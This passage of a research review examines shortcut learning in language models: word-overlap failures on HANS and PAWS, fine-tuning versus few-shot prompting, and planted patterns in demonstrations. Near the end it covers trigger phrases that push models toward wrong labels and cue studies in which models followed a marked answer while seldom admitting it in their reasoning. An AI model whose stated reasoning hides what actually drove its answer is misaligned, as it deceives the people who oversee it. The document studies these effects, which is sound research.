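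Fine-tuning raised scores on the ordinary test sets by 33 to 47 points and lowered them on all three challenge sets. The drop was largest on the HANS pairs whose hypothesis reuses the premise's words but does not follow from it. Median accuracy on those pairs fell below 10%, while it reached 100% on the pairs whose hypothesis does follow. BERT had shown the same pattern after training on all of MNLI, and RoBERTa-large showed it after about 1,500 examples.

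Utama and colleagues point out that the untrained model did better on HANS than on MNLI. But guessing gives 50% on HANS and 33% on MNLI, so comparing raw scores makes the HANS result look better than it was. Measured as a share of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, the untrained model reached 27% on MNLI and 25% on HANS, so it did about as poorly where overlap was misleading. After fine-tuning, it reached 76% on MNLI and 10% on HANS.

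The result did not depend on the template. With three automatically generated templates, accuracy on HANS fell from 61–62% to 53–56%. RoBERTa-base and two sizes of BERT started lower, at 55–58%, and all fell to about 50%, which is chance. The number of training steps mattered less than the amount of data. The model did better on HANS when trained on 32 examples per class than on 512, even when it trained for as many steps as one pass through the 512 would take. A larger sample probably contains more pairs in which overlap goes with entailment, and hardly any in which it does not.

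### Keeping the weights close to their pretrained values

Utama and colleagues treat the loss as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old ability while learning a new task. Their remedy adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values:

L = α · L_task + (1 − α) · (λ/2) · Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_task is the usual training loss, which is high when the model predicts the wrong labels. Each θᵢ is a weight's current value and θᵢ* is its pretrained value, so the sum grows as the weights move away from where they started. The constant λ, set to 5,000, controls the strength of the penalty. The mixing factor α rises during training. In a 1,000-step run, it would start at about 0.002, reach 0.5 at step 600 and end at 0.98, so the penalty dominates early in training and the task loss dominates later. The method they adapted also gives more protection to the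 weights that matter most for the old task. Identifying those weights requires the pretraining data, so they protected all weights equally.

The penalty recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS, 7.5 of the 22.2 lost on PAWS and 5.3 of the 14.6 lost on the Scramble Test. It lowered scores on the ordinary test sets by at most 1.6 points and helped most with about 32 examples per class. A simpler remedy, freezing the lowest 18 layers, did slightly better on HANS (61.6%) but lowered the MNLI score by 7.8 points and made the Scramble Test result worse.

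These gains support the forgetting explanation, but the repaired model was still only about ten points above chance on HANS. Du and colleagues found that BERT-base also stayed below 70% on HANS with every method they reviewed. *UNMASK* (2026) uses product of experts, which trains the main model alongside a second one that has learned only the suspected shortcuts, so the main model gains little by learning them again. This raised BERT-base's accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs from 9.5% to 54.3%, though the result varied by nearly 19 points between runs. Accuracy on MNLI fell by 0.9 points.

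### GPT-3 against BERT and RoBERTa

Si and colleagues used code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that they call GPT-3. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a GPT-3.5 model pretrained on ordinary text and a large amount of source code. Each prompt contained 16 randomly chosen demonstrations from MNLI or the Quora questions. The BERT and RoBERTa models, with about 350 million weights each, were fine-tuned on the full training sets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

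| Model | MNLI | HANS | Gap, MNLI to HANS | Quora questions | PAWS | Gap, Quora to PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 71.4 | 14.8 | 91.3 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| RoBERTa | 89.1 | 77.1 | 12.0 | 89.0 | 39.5 | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 | 77.6 | 75.3 | 2.3 | 83.5 | 73.7 | 9.8 |

Si and colleagues conclude that few-shot prompting generalises better than fine-tuning smaller models, but their evidence from HANS is thin. RoBERTa scored 1.8 points higher than GPT-3 on HANS, so GPT-3's smaller gap between MNLI and HANS comes entirely from its lower MNLI score. If GPT-3 had matched RoBERTa on MNLI and scored the same on HANS, its gap would have been 13.8 points. Adjusting for guessing also brings the two models' gaps closer together. GPT-3 covered 66% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score on MNLI and 51% on HANS, while RoBERTa covered 84% and 54%. On this measure, GPT-3's drop is about half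 of RoBERTa's, compared with a fifth on raw scores.

A small gap can also mean that a model does poorly on both datasets. In an appendix, text-curie-001, a much smaller model than GPT-3, has a gap of 8.0 points between the Quora questions and PAWS, compared with 9.8 for GPT-3. But it scored 40.1% and 32.1%, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The stronger result is on PAWS, where GPT-3 beat both fine-tuned models by more than 30 points. However, accuracy figures in Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, imply that only about 28% of the pairs in the Quora part of PAWS are paraphrases. If Si and colleagues used the same pairs, a model that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score about 72%, close to GPT-3's 73.7%. The fine-tuned models called nearly every high-overlap pair a paraphrase and GPT-3 clearly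 did not, but its overall score does not measure how well it told paraphrases from non-paraphrases.

GPT-3 scored 80.5% on PAWS with four demonstrations, which is harder to explain by a bias toward one answer. Increasing the demonstrations from four to 16 raised its accuracy on the Quora questions from 78.2% to 83.5% but lowered it on PAWS by 6.8 points. Utama and colleagues had found the same trade-off when they fine-tuned on more examples. The GPT-3 result is a single comparison without repeated draws of demonstrations, so it may be noise, but one would not expect the drop on PAWS if frozen weights kept a model from picking up shortcuts from its examples.

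Si and colleagues also ran tests that don't involve word overlap, and GPT-3 did better on these in absolute terms. On AdvGLUE, which makes small adversarial changes to standard test items, GPT-3 averaged 69.3% and RoBERTa 51.7%, although RoBERTa was ahead on the original items. On one set of yes-or-no questions that experts had minimally edited to change the answer, GPT-3 scored 80.0% and RoBERTa 71.1%. In reading comprehension, GPT-3 did equally well on new kinds of text whether its demonstrations came from those texts or from the original ones. These results are better evidence for robustness than the gap on HANS.

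### Which kinds of overlap still misled GPT-3

HANS tests three versions of the overlap heuristic. When the premise entailed the hypothesis, GPT-3's accuracy was between 84% and 88% on all three. When it did not, accuracy was nearly perfect if the hypothesis merely reused the premise's words. Accuracy was near chance if the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise, as in "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced", and below chance if it was a complete clause of the premise, as in "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

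*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on models from 2023, with no demonstrations and with three chosen at random from MNLI. The table gives percent accuracy on pairs whose second sentence does not follow from the first. The GPT-3 row comes from Si and colleagues.

| Model | Demonstrations | Reused words | Unbroken stretch | Complete clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
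| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 16 | 96.9 | 53.7 | 42.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3 | 38.7 | 23.3 | 9.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 0 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 3 | 92.9 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 99.3 | 71.3 | 92.0 |

The same unevenness appears in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini Pro but is mostly gone in GPT-4. Si and colleagues guessed that the remaining errors came from pretraining. That could explain the zero-shot failures, since zero-shot prompts contain no examples from which a model could learn the heuristic.

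The demonstrations made GPT-3.5 Turbo much less accurate on the shortcut tests, though its accuracy on MNLI rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. Label imbalance may have contributed. Three random examples from a three-class dataset include all three classes only about 22% of the time. Otherwise, one label appears at least twice, and a model with majority label bias would favor it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning in the few-shot prompt brought GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy back up to 75.3% on reused words, but only to 22.0% on complete clauses.

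### Model size, training data or method

Si and colleagues compared models that differed in several ways. GPT-3 was far larger than RoBERTa, was pretrained on different text and learned from 16 examples instead of hundreds of thousands. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the small gap comes from prompting, the training data, the training objective or the architecture.

Bandel and colleagues showed in the same month that model size matters among fine-tuned models. They trained two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on the part of HANS where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. The table gives median accuracy in percent over six runs on pairs where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, after one and six passes through the training data.

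| Model | One pass | Six passes |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.6 | 43.5 |
| BERT-large | 27.6 | 68.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 9.7 | 76.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 81.4 | 92.4 |

Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.8% and 89.3% throughout, so testing on MNLI alone would not have revealed any of this. After six training passes, RoBERTa-large averaged 96% across pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and pairs where it does not. GPT-3 averaged 92.4% on the same kind of pair, based on Si and colleagues' breakdown. A fine-tuned model several hundred times smaller than the original GPT-3 therefore did slightly better on a test for the shortcut that prompting was supposed to avoid.

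Some of the improvement is a change of bias rather than better judgement. BERT-base's accuracy on pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise fell from 97.3% to 62.0% as its accuracy on the other pairs rose, leaving it at about 53% overall. Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on overlap by the difference between the two accuracies, which for BERT-base shrank from 93.7 to 18.5 points even though the model was still almost guessing.

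Longer training seems to help because MNLI contains a few counterexamples, fewer than one in a thousand, and a model needs time to learn from them. Utama and colleagues' largest training set had only 1,536 examples, so it would contain one or two counterexamples at most, which may be why more passes did not help. Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models learn better from rare cases because they already handle such cases better after pretraining. The larger models predicted words 15% to 33% better than the smaller ones in unlikely sentences, but only 4% to 8% better in likely sentences.

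The same treatment did not work on PAWS. After six passes, RoBERTa-large identified only 23.9% of the non-paraphrases, and the best model, ELECTRA-large, reached 56.6% accuracy overall. These experiments tested only models that were small by 2022 standards, so they leave open whether a fine-tuned model of GPT-3's size would have matched GPT-3's result on PAWS.

A direct comparison of prompting and fine-tuning needs the same model for both. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) tested seven OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. Each model got 16 examples, either as demonstrations or for prompt-based fine-tuning, and the study repeated this with ten sets of examples. With examples from RTE, the prompted 30B model beat the fine-tuned 125M model by 11 points on the word-overlap part of HANS. Si and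 colleagues had also compared a larger prompted model with a smaller fine-tuned one, which makes prompting look better. Between models of equal size, fine-tuning led by 12 points at 6.7 billion parameters and 11 points at 13 billion, while prompting led by 2 points at 30 billion.

Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning did better at 30 billion parameters, but these averages do not support that. In some comparisons, they also kept whichever version of the fine-tuned model did best on HANS, which gave fine-tuning an unfair advantage. It is safer to conclude that the two methods performed about equally at that size. With MNLI, only the largest prompted model generalised well to HANS, and only in four of ten runs. On the Quora questions, most models of either kind did no better than always giving the more common answer, so the study provides little evidence about PAWS.

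*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a 2023 comparison had again set smaller fine-tuned models against larger prompted ones.

Pretraining data may matter as much as size. In Si and colleagues' appendix, text-davinci-001, a 175B model given the same 16 demonstrations as code-davinci-002, scored 72.4% on the Quora questions and 42.4% on PAWS, a gap of 30.0 points. It did little better on PAWS than the fine-tuned models, so prompting alone does not protect a model from the shortcut.

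Mueller and colleagues tested several families of prompted models on grammar. In one task, eight demonstrations turned statements into questions, and all of them fit two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main one. The test sentences separated the rules, as in "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", where the question should begin with the main auxiliary, "Haven't". Among the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, code-davinci-002 generalised best, and the 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Mueller and colleagues credit training on source code. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the models differ in other ways too and the CodeLlama they tested was instruction-tuned.

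Prompted models have since caught up on MNLI, so they no longer have the handicap that made GPT-3's gap so small. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* reports that Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% with no demonstrations and a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base scored 87.8%. The paper does not test word overlap, but it compares the two methods on other shortcuts by deleting nouns. With the nouns deleted, RoBERTa kept 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI, and four open models kept 47% to 70% without fine-tuning. Size made little difference, with OLMo 3 keeping 68% at 7 billion weights and 70% at 32 billion. The other models showed a wide gap between MNLI and ANLI, but Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. That result comes from one model on 400 items per task.

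### Lopsided demonstrations and an added instruction

The tests on HANS and PAWS used randomly chosen demonstrations. Si and colleagues also gave GPT-3 deliberately one-sided demonstrations in two tests of social bias.

In WinoBias, a model must work out which of two people a pronoun refers to. The answer fits a stereotype about men's and women's occupations in half the sentences and goes against one in the other half. The scores here are for the harder type of sentence, in which grammar does not settle the answer. With 16 demonstrations, half of them stereotypical, GPT-3 scored 89.2% on the stereotypical sentences and 81.1% on the others. When all the demonstrations were stereotypical sentences of the harder type, it scored 93.4% and 42.4%. When all of them went against the stereotype, it scored 50.8% and 80.8%, so its bias had reversed.

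Placing the anti-stereotypical demonstrations last widened the gap in favour of stereotypes from 8.1 to 21.0 points, contrary to what recency bias would predict. Si and colleagues could not explain this.

The demonstrations also affected whether GPT-3 answered from a passage or from memory. Si and colleagues took questions that GPT-3 had answered correctly from memory and added a passage in which they had replaced the right answer with another name. When the passages in the demonstrations were unaltered, GPT-3 still gave its original answer 59.1% of the time. When those passages had replaced names too, it gave its original answer 4.5% of the time and the passage's answer 85.4% of the time.

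BBQ, the other bias test, asks multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Some questions are ambiguous, and the right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. Others include enough information to identify the person. The bias score measures how strongly the model favours the stereotype when it names someone, with 0 meaning no preference. The prompts contained eight demonstrations, except in the first row.

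| Demonstrations | Accuracy, ambiguous (%) | Accuracy, clear (%) | Bias score, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5 | 43.2 | 3.7 |
| Balanced mix | 96.8 | 76.0 | 2.4 |
| Ambiguous, correctly answered | 99.9 | 13.2 | 0.0 |
| Ambiguous, answered with the stereotype | 2.6 | 97.3 | 24.7 |
| Ambiguous, answered against the stereotype | 2.5 | 97.0 | 23.6 |
| Answered with the stereotype, plus an instruction | 96.6 | 51.5 | 1.9 |

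When its demonstrations were biased, GPT-3 seems to have learned to name a person every time, and then to have chosen the person by the associations it already had. Si and colleagues say instead that it picks up the bias in its demonstrations, but demonstrations that went against the stereotype left it almost as stereotyped (a score of 23.6) as demonstrations that followed it (24.7). Neither prompt included the answer "cannot be determined". When the demonstrations were correctly answered ambiguous questions, GPT-3 declined to name anyone even when the text gave the answer.

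The instruction in the last row, which Si and colleagues placed before each test question, told the model to treat people from different groups equally and to choose the unknown option when it had too little information. It overrode eight demonstrations that did the opposite. It was the only part of the prompt that pointed to the right answer, whereas in Webson and Pavlick's tests the instruction added little because the demonstrations were already correct.

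The instruction also lowered accuracy on the clear questions from 97.3% to 51.5%, as GPT-3 often chose "unknown" even when the text named the person. Si and colleagues leave open whether the model understood the request or reacted to certain keywords. The test cannot distinguish between the two because the instruction names the correct option for half the questions.

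## Shortcuts picked up from the prompt itself

A model may pick up shortcuts from its prompt, although Brown and colleagues expected few-shot prompting to avoid them because it does not change the model's weights. In Si and colleagues' tests, GPT-3's social biases could reverse depending on the demonstrations. Researchers at Microsoft and NVIDIA had looked for such shortcuts in January 2022, using a model with 530 billion weights. Later studies planted false patterns in the demonstrations and measured how often models followed them.

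### Megatron-Turing NLG on HANS

*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* reports a test in which models were given solved HANS pairs and answered "True" or "False" for a new one. The 1.5B GPT-2 stayed close to chance regardless of the number of solved pairs, while the 530B model scored about 70% with two.

With no demonstrations, the 530B model assigned only 70% of its probability on average to the words "True" and "False", and it strongly favored one class. Two demonstrations raised that share to 100% and reduced the bias. Most pretraining checkpoints did best with exactly two demonstrations, so they seem to have helped mainly by showing the answer format and correcting the bias.

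In their main set-up, the researchers never used demonstrations from the same HANS grammatical template as the test pair, and adding more demonstrations usually lowered accuracy. Without this restriction, accuracy rose substantially as they added more. They concluded that the examples in a prompt, like those used in fine-tuning, have to match the test items for the best results, and that in-context learning therefore does not automatically solve overfitting on narrow data.

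Label copying could also explain the rise. Each HANS template has a single correct answer, so a demonstration from the same template as the test pair always has the right label. If all 30 templates are equally common, the chance that at least one of n demonstrations matches the test pair is 1 − (29/30)ⁿ, or 24% for 8 demonstrations and 66% for 32. A model that learned no grammar and only copied the label of the most similar sentence would therefore become more accurate as n increased. Copying is itself a shortcut, so this explanation supports the researchers' conclusion. The fall in accuracy with dissimilar demonstrations is weaker evidence for that conclusion because, as the researchers suggest, extra examples may simply distract weaker models.

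The proportion of labels also had a large effect, as majority label bias would predict. The fewer non-entailed pairs the prompt contained, the less often the model answered "non-entailment". Showing the model two entailed pairs and no others offset its bias towards "non-entailment" and raised accuracy from 70.2% to 73%, although such a prompt cannot teach the difference between the classes. Using more demonstrations and moving the decision threshold raised accuracy to 78.6%. Bias towards one answer therefore caused part of the error, as in Zhao and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.

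The direction of that bias is puzzling. The researchers say the model relied on word overlap by default, which would make it answer "entailment" too often on HANS. But if showing it only entailed pairs helped, it must have been answering "non-entailment" too often with the ordinary two-shot prompt.

Scale and longer pretraining helped. The version trained on 270 billion tokens could benefit even from demonstrations that matched the test pair less closely. After the corrections for bias, most of the constructions the model still got wrong also confuse people.

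### Correct examples that fit a false rule

Every demonstration in the HANS study was a fair example of the task. The demonstrations in Hindsight Neglect, a test that asks whether someone was right to take a bet, are correct but misleading. The test was an anonymous entry to the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. The contest's organisers, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), report in *Inverse Scaling* that they gave prizes to 11 of 99 submissions, including Hindsight Neglect.

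The correct answer depends on the bet's expected value, which is the average result if the person could take it many times. Each prompt has ten solved examples. Here are two of them and a test question:

- **Example:** Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of earning $5. The expected value is 0.91 × (−900) + 0.09 × 5 = −$818.55. He loses $900, and the answer is "N".
- **Example:** David has a 30% chance of losing $5 and a 70% chance of earning $250. The expected value is 0.30 × (−5) + 0.70 × 250 = $173.50. He earns $250, and the answer is "Y".
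- **Test:** David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5. The expected value is 0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −$46.70. He earns $5, and the right answer is "N".

In all ten examples, people win the good bets and lose the bad ones, so "Was the expected value positive?" and "Did the person win?" have the same answer in every example. In the test, they have opposite answers. A model that answers the second question instead of the first gets every test question wrong.

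The smallest models scored about 50%, and accuracy fell below chance in models trained with more than about 10²² arithmetic operations. The fall was strong in DeepMind's and Anthropic's models. Accuracy in Google's PaLM models fell and then recovered at the largest size, and GPT-4 did well. McKenzie and colleagues' explanation is that small models can neither do the task nor detect the false pattern, while larger ones detect it and become consistently wrong.

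A model could also have learned the outcome rule from ordinary text, where people often call a bet that paid off a good decision. Since the outcomes agree with the expected values in every prompt, the test does not separate this influence from the effect of the demonstrations. The questions are not ambiguous, as crowd workers agreed with all the labels they checked.

Another winner, Repetitive Algebra, gives nine equations whose answer is 39, then one whose answer is 35, then a question whose answer is 39. A model that copies the latest answer instead of the most common one gets the question wrong. GPT-3 and the Anthropic models did worse as they got larger, which McKenzie and colleagues interpreted as a surprisingly strong recency bias in larger models. PaLM improved with size, and GPT-4 was almost perfect.

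### A planted word or sentence

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted the false pattern in the text of the demonstrations. They ended every demonstration that had one label, such as "positive", with a trigger, such as a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." The model could then label a new review by its sentiment or by whether it contained the trigger. They added the trigger only to test texts with the other label, so a model that relied on it would answer wrongly.

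Tang and colleagues used four demonstrations and averaged results over the ten prompts that did best on validation data. The datasets were three collections of reviews, including SST-2, and a set of social media posts labelled as offensive or not. The table gives results for Meta's OPT models, and its last two columns average the reported drops across the four datasets.

| Model | SST-2 accuracy without triggers (%) | SST-2 drop, word (points) | SST-2 drop, sentence | Average drop, word | Average drop, sentence |
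|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 90.1 | 5.8 | 21.8 | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| OPT 2.7B | 86.1 | 0.8 | 27.4 | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| OPT 6.7B | 93.5 | 8.5 | 23.6 | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| OPT 13B | 96.0 | 20.6 | 33.7 | 18.9 | 32.9 |

Accuracy hardly changed when Tang and colleagues put the triggers only in the demonstrations or only in the test texts, so the drop comes from having them in both. The drop is large enough to show that these models learned a false rule from four examples with no change to their weights.

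Tang and colleagues also conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts, but their evidence is mixed. With the word, only the 13B model stands out. With the sentence, the average drop in accuracy is about the same at every size, and on one set of product reviews the 13B model lost the least of the four (34.6 points, against 49.2 to 58.6). The smallest GPT-2 model lost only 0.2 points on SST-2 with the word, while GPT-2 Large lost 51.1, but the smallest model started at 50.2%, which is about chance, so this gap is weak evidence for an effect of size.

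A second task, extracting a film director's name from a question, does not support the claim about size either. Tang and colleagues put the trigger on both sides of the director's name in the demonstrations and around an actor's name in the test questions. When the trigger was a word, OPT 1.3B lost 15.6 points and OPT 13B lost 6.6.

Triggers had the most effect at the end of the text and the least at random positions. A writing style, such as Shakespearean English, also worked as a trigger, which makes accidental shortcuts in real prompts more plausible. Adding demonstrations generally reduced the drop, but choosing better ones did not.

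The most surprising result is that a trigger in one of eight demonstrations did more harm than a trigger in four. This fits label copying better than Tang and colleagues' interpretation that models are very good at spotting shortcuts. A model learning a rule should follow it more closely after four examples than after one. With label copying, a single trigger could do more harm because the only demonstration that shares an odd sentence with the test text is also the one most similar to it.

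### Lopsided HANS examples for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Another 2023 experiment planted patterns in HANS-style prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers picked six grammatical types, such as passives, for which HANS has both entailed and non-entailed pairs. For each type, they wrote prompts with 16 correctly labelled demonstrations. In one version, eight were entailed pairs of that type and eight were non-entailed pairs from SNLI, so the grammatical type always went with entailment. The other version reversed this, so the type always went with non-entailment. The even split between labels rules out majority label bias. The researchers tested the models on 1,000 entailed and 1,000 non-entailed pairs of the same type and repeated the test with five random draws of demonstrations.

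Most of the patterns did little harm. When the demonstrations linked prepositional phrases to non-entailment, GPT-4 improved from 96% to 100% on sentences with such phrases, while GPT-3.5 fell from 89% to 85%. The clearest failures involved clauses that follow a verb. "The professors knew that the students ran" implies that the students ran, but "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" does not imply that the tourists shouted. The table gives the percentage accuracy on sentences of this type and the difference, in percentage points, between accuracy on entailed and non-entailed pairs.

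| Demonstrations | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-3.5 gap | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 81 | 58 | 84 |
| Type always entailed | 56 | 86 | 67 | 66 |
| Type never entailed | 78 | 30 | 51 | 98 |

With demonstrations in which the type was never entailed, GPT-4 gave nearly every test pair the same answer, but GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by 19 points. Both models already strongly favored one answer without demonstrations, and the changes suggest that GPT-3.5 favored entailment and GPT-4 favored non-entailment. A misleading prompt can therefore improve a model's score by countering its bias, as the two entailed pairs did for Megatron-Turing NLG. The researchers concluded that GPT-3.5 was easier to mislead than GPT-4, which was true for most of the six types but not for this one.

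The same researchers also tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would copy the label of a similar demonstration. They gave each model one solved example that was almost identical to the test item, but a small edit had changed its meaning and its answer, so copying the label would always be wrong. On two sets of edited NLI pairs, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from about 75% to about 90%, and GPT-4's stayed at about 90%. The example may have drawn attention to the words that mattered, but a model could also have learned to give a different answer from the one in the prompt.

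### Why larger models might be more exposed

A model that is better at finding patterns in demonstrations should also find more of the false ones. In their survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) use this to explain reports that larger models use more shortcuts. They base the explanation on Pan and colleagues' finding that only larger models learn more from additional demonstrations. The results on flipped labels also support it, since the models that followed the reversed rule were mostly large.

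But better pattern-finding does not by itself favour the false rule. If a model weighs possible rules by how well they fit the prompt, as in Xie and colleagues' theory, the examples in Hindsight Neglect don't change the odds between the two rules, because both predict all ten answers. The examples only make rules that fit neither pattern less likely. For example, suppose a model initially gives a 90% probability to "the answers are random", 8% to the outcome rule and 2% to the expected-value rule (invented numbers). Random answers have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels. After the examples, the model gives about 79% to the outcome rule, 20% to the expected-value rule and 1% to random answers, so it answers the test question wrongly. If the 8% and 2% were swapped, the same examples would lead it to the right answer.

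This would explain why accuracy can fall as models get larger and then recover. A small model finds no rule and stays at chance. A larger one learns from the examples that the answers follow a rule and settles on the simpler one. A still larger one may do the task well because it finds expected value just as easy to apply and recognises that the question asks about it.

The evidence fits this account better than the claim that larger models are always more vulnerable to shortcuts. PaLM recovered on Hindsight Neglect, GPT-4 did well on it, and the longest-trained Megatron-Turing model gained from demonstrations that did not match the test. Tang and colleagues tested models of only up to 13 billion parameters, which may not have reached the point where accuracy recovers. Those models could already classify the sentiment of film reviews accurately, however, and this account does not explain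 why a meaningless sentence still overrode that ability.

### Planted patterns in newer models

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used easy multiple-choice questions as demonstrations and marked the right answers with a black square. The test question came from the MMLU exam, and its square could be next to a wrong option. They counted how often a model switched to the marked option after choosing a different one without the square. All the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and a second model judged whether the first had acknowledged the square's influence in that reasoning. The table gives percentages.

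| Model | Switched, black square | Switched, white square | Admitted the black square's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 15.2 | 12.1 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.4 | 14.6 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 12.9 | 8.2 | 25.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.1 | 9.9 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 21.6 | 14.4 | 35.0 |

Adding a harmless phrase to the question made these models switch answers only 1% to 4% of the time, so the square clearly had an effect. Models trained to reason at length were not consistently less affected by it. DeepSeek-R1 switched less often than DeepSeek-V3, but Google's reasoning model switched more often than its ordinary counterpart. The reasoning models' explanations mentioned the influence much more often, though still in a minority of cases, so a shortcut from the prompt can change an answer without appearing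 in the explanation.

Following the square can be reasonable, since it marks the right answer in every example. One Gemini response reasoned that the user wanted it to choose the marked option, and a model that treated the square as an answer key would be following the prompt. The test shows that models notice the pattern and often act on it, but it gives less evidence about whether they can tell a useful pattern from a misleading one.

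The same ambiguity affects the meaningless questions that Nowak and colleagues wrote. The models exploited the answer pattern in these questions in different ways. OpenAI's GPT-OSS referred directly to the demonstration answers in its reasoning, while Qwen3-8B consistently scored above 50% without mentioning them. Gemma 3 27B benefited less reliably. Several models fell close to chance when dashes replaced the option letters and answers were written out in full, so the pattern was much harder to use without letters.

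Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, tested whether such weaknesses come from pretraining or from the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion weights on seven misleading cues, including Hindsight Neglect and the marked squares. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning. Across all the cues, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B switched from a right answer to the suggested wrong one about 5,950 times, compared with 11 times for the base version. Three other families showed the same pattern, but the base version of Qwen2.5-7B switched more often than the tuned one.

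Gupta and colleagues conclude that the later training largely shapes the weakness. That may be true for cues such as a user's suggested answer, but Tang and colleagues' results make it doubtful for demonstrations, because OPT models without instruction tuning readily followed planted triggers. Gupta and colleagues' prompts were also conversations with an assistant, a format that suits the tuned models better. A base model that rarely answers correctly in that format has few correct answers for a cue to change.

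Repeated patterns can also mislead recent models outside few-shot prompts. *Pattern over Pixels* (2026) gave models screenshots in which one of several repeated elements differed from the others. In some reasoning traces, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models described the difference, and even estimated the right value, before giving the value that fitted the pattern. The traces are selected examples, so they show that a model can notice evidence against a pattern and still follow it, but not how often this happens.

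Demonstrations can also remove a shortcut. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models predicted grades from data that included misleading features. Without demonstrations, Claude models and OpenAI's o3 did worse in some set-ups when they reasoned for longer. Adding demonstrations eliminated the decline in all the Claude models and in o3, but not in the smaller o3-mini. The demonstrations presumably showed which features went with the grades, whereas the planted patterns misled models.

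Training can also make a model less likely to learn false patterns from its examples. In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) trained small Transformers to classify images from labelled examples in their input. In one task, the models had to tell waterbirds from landbirds when 90% of the examples in each class had the expected background, water or land. Models trained in the usual way relied on the background. The researchers then kept the skewed examples but trained the models to classify new images in which the background did not predict the type of bird. With further changes to stop the models from memorising the task, this method matched and sometimes beat standard methods for avoiding shortcuts.

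A model trained on the bird task alone did not resist false patterns in other tasks. Training on many artificial tasks, each with its own misleading feature, helped the model resist such features in new tasks of the same kind, but less reliably in tasks that differed more. Language models learn from far more varied text, most of which probably does not penalise them for following a pattern that happens to hold throughout a prompt.
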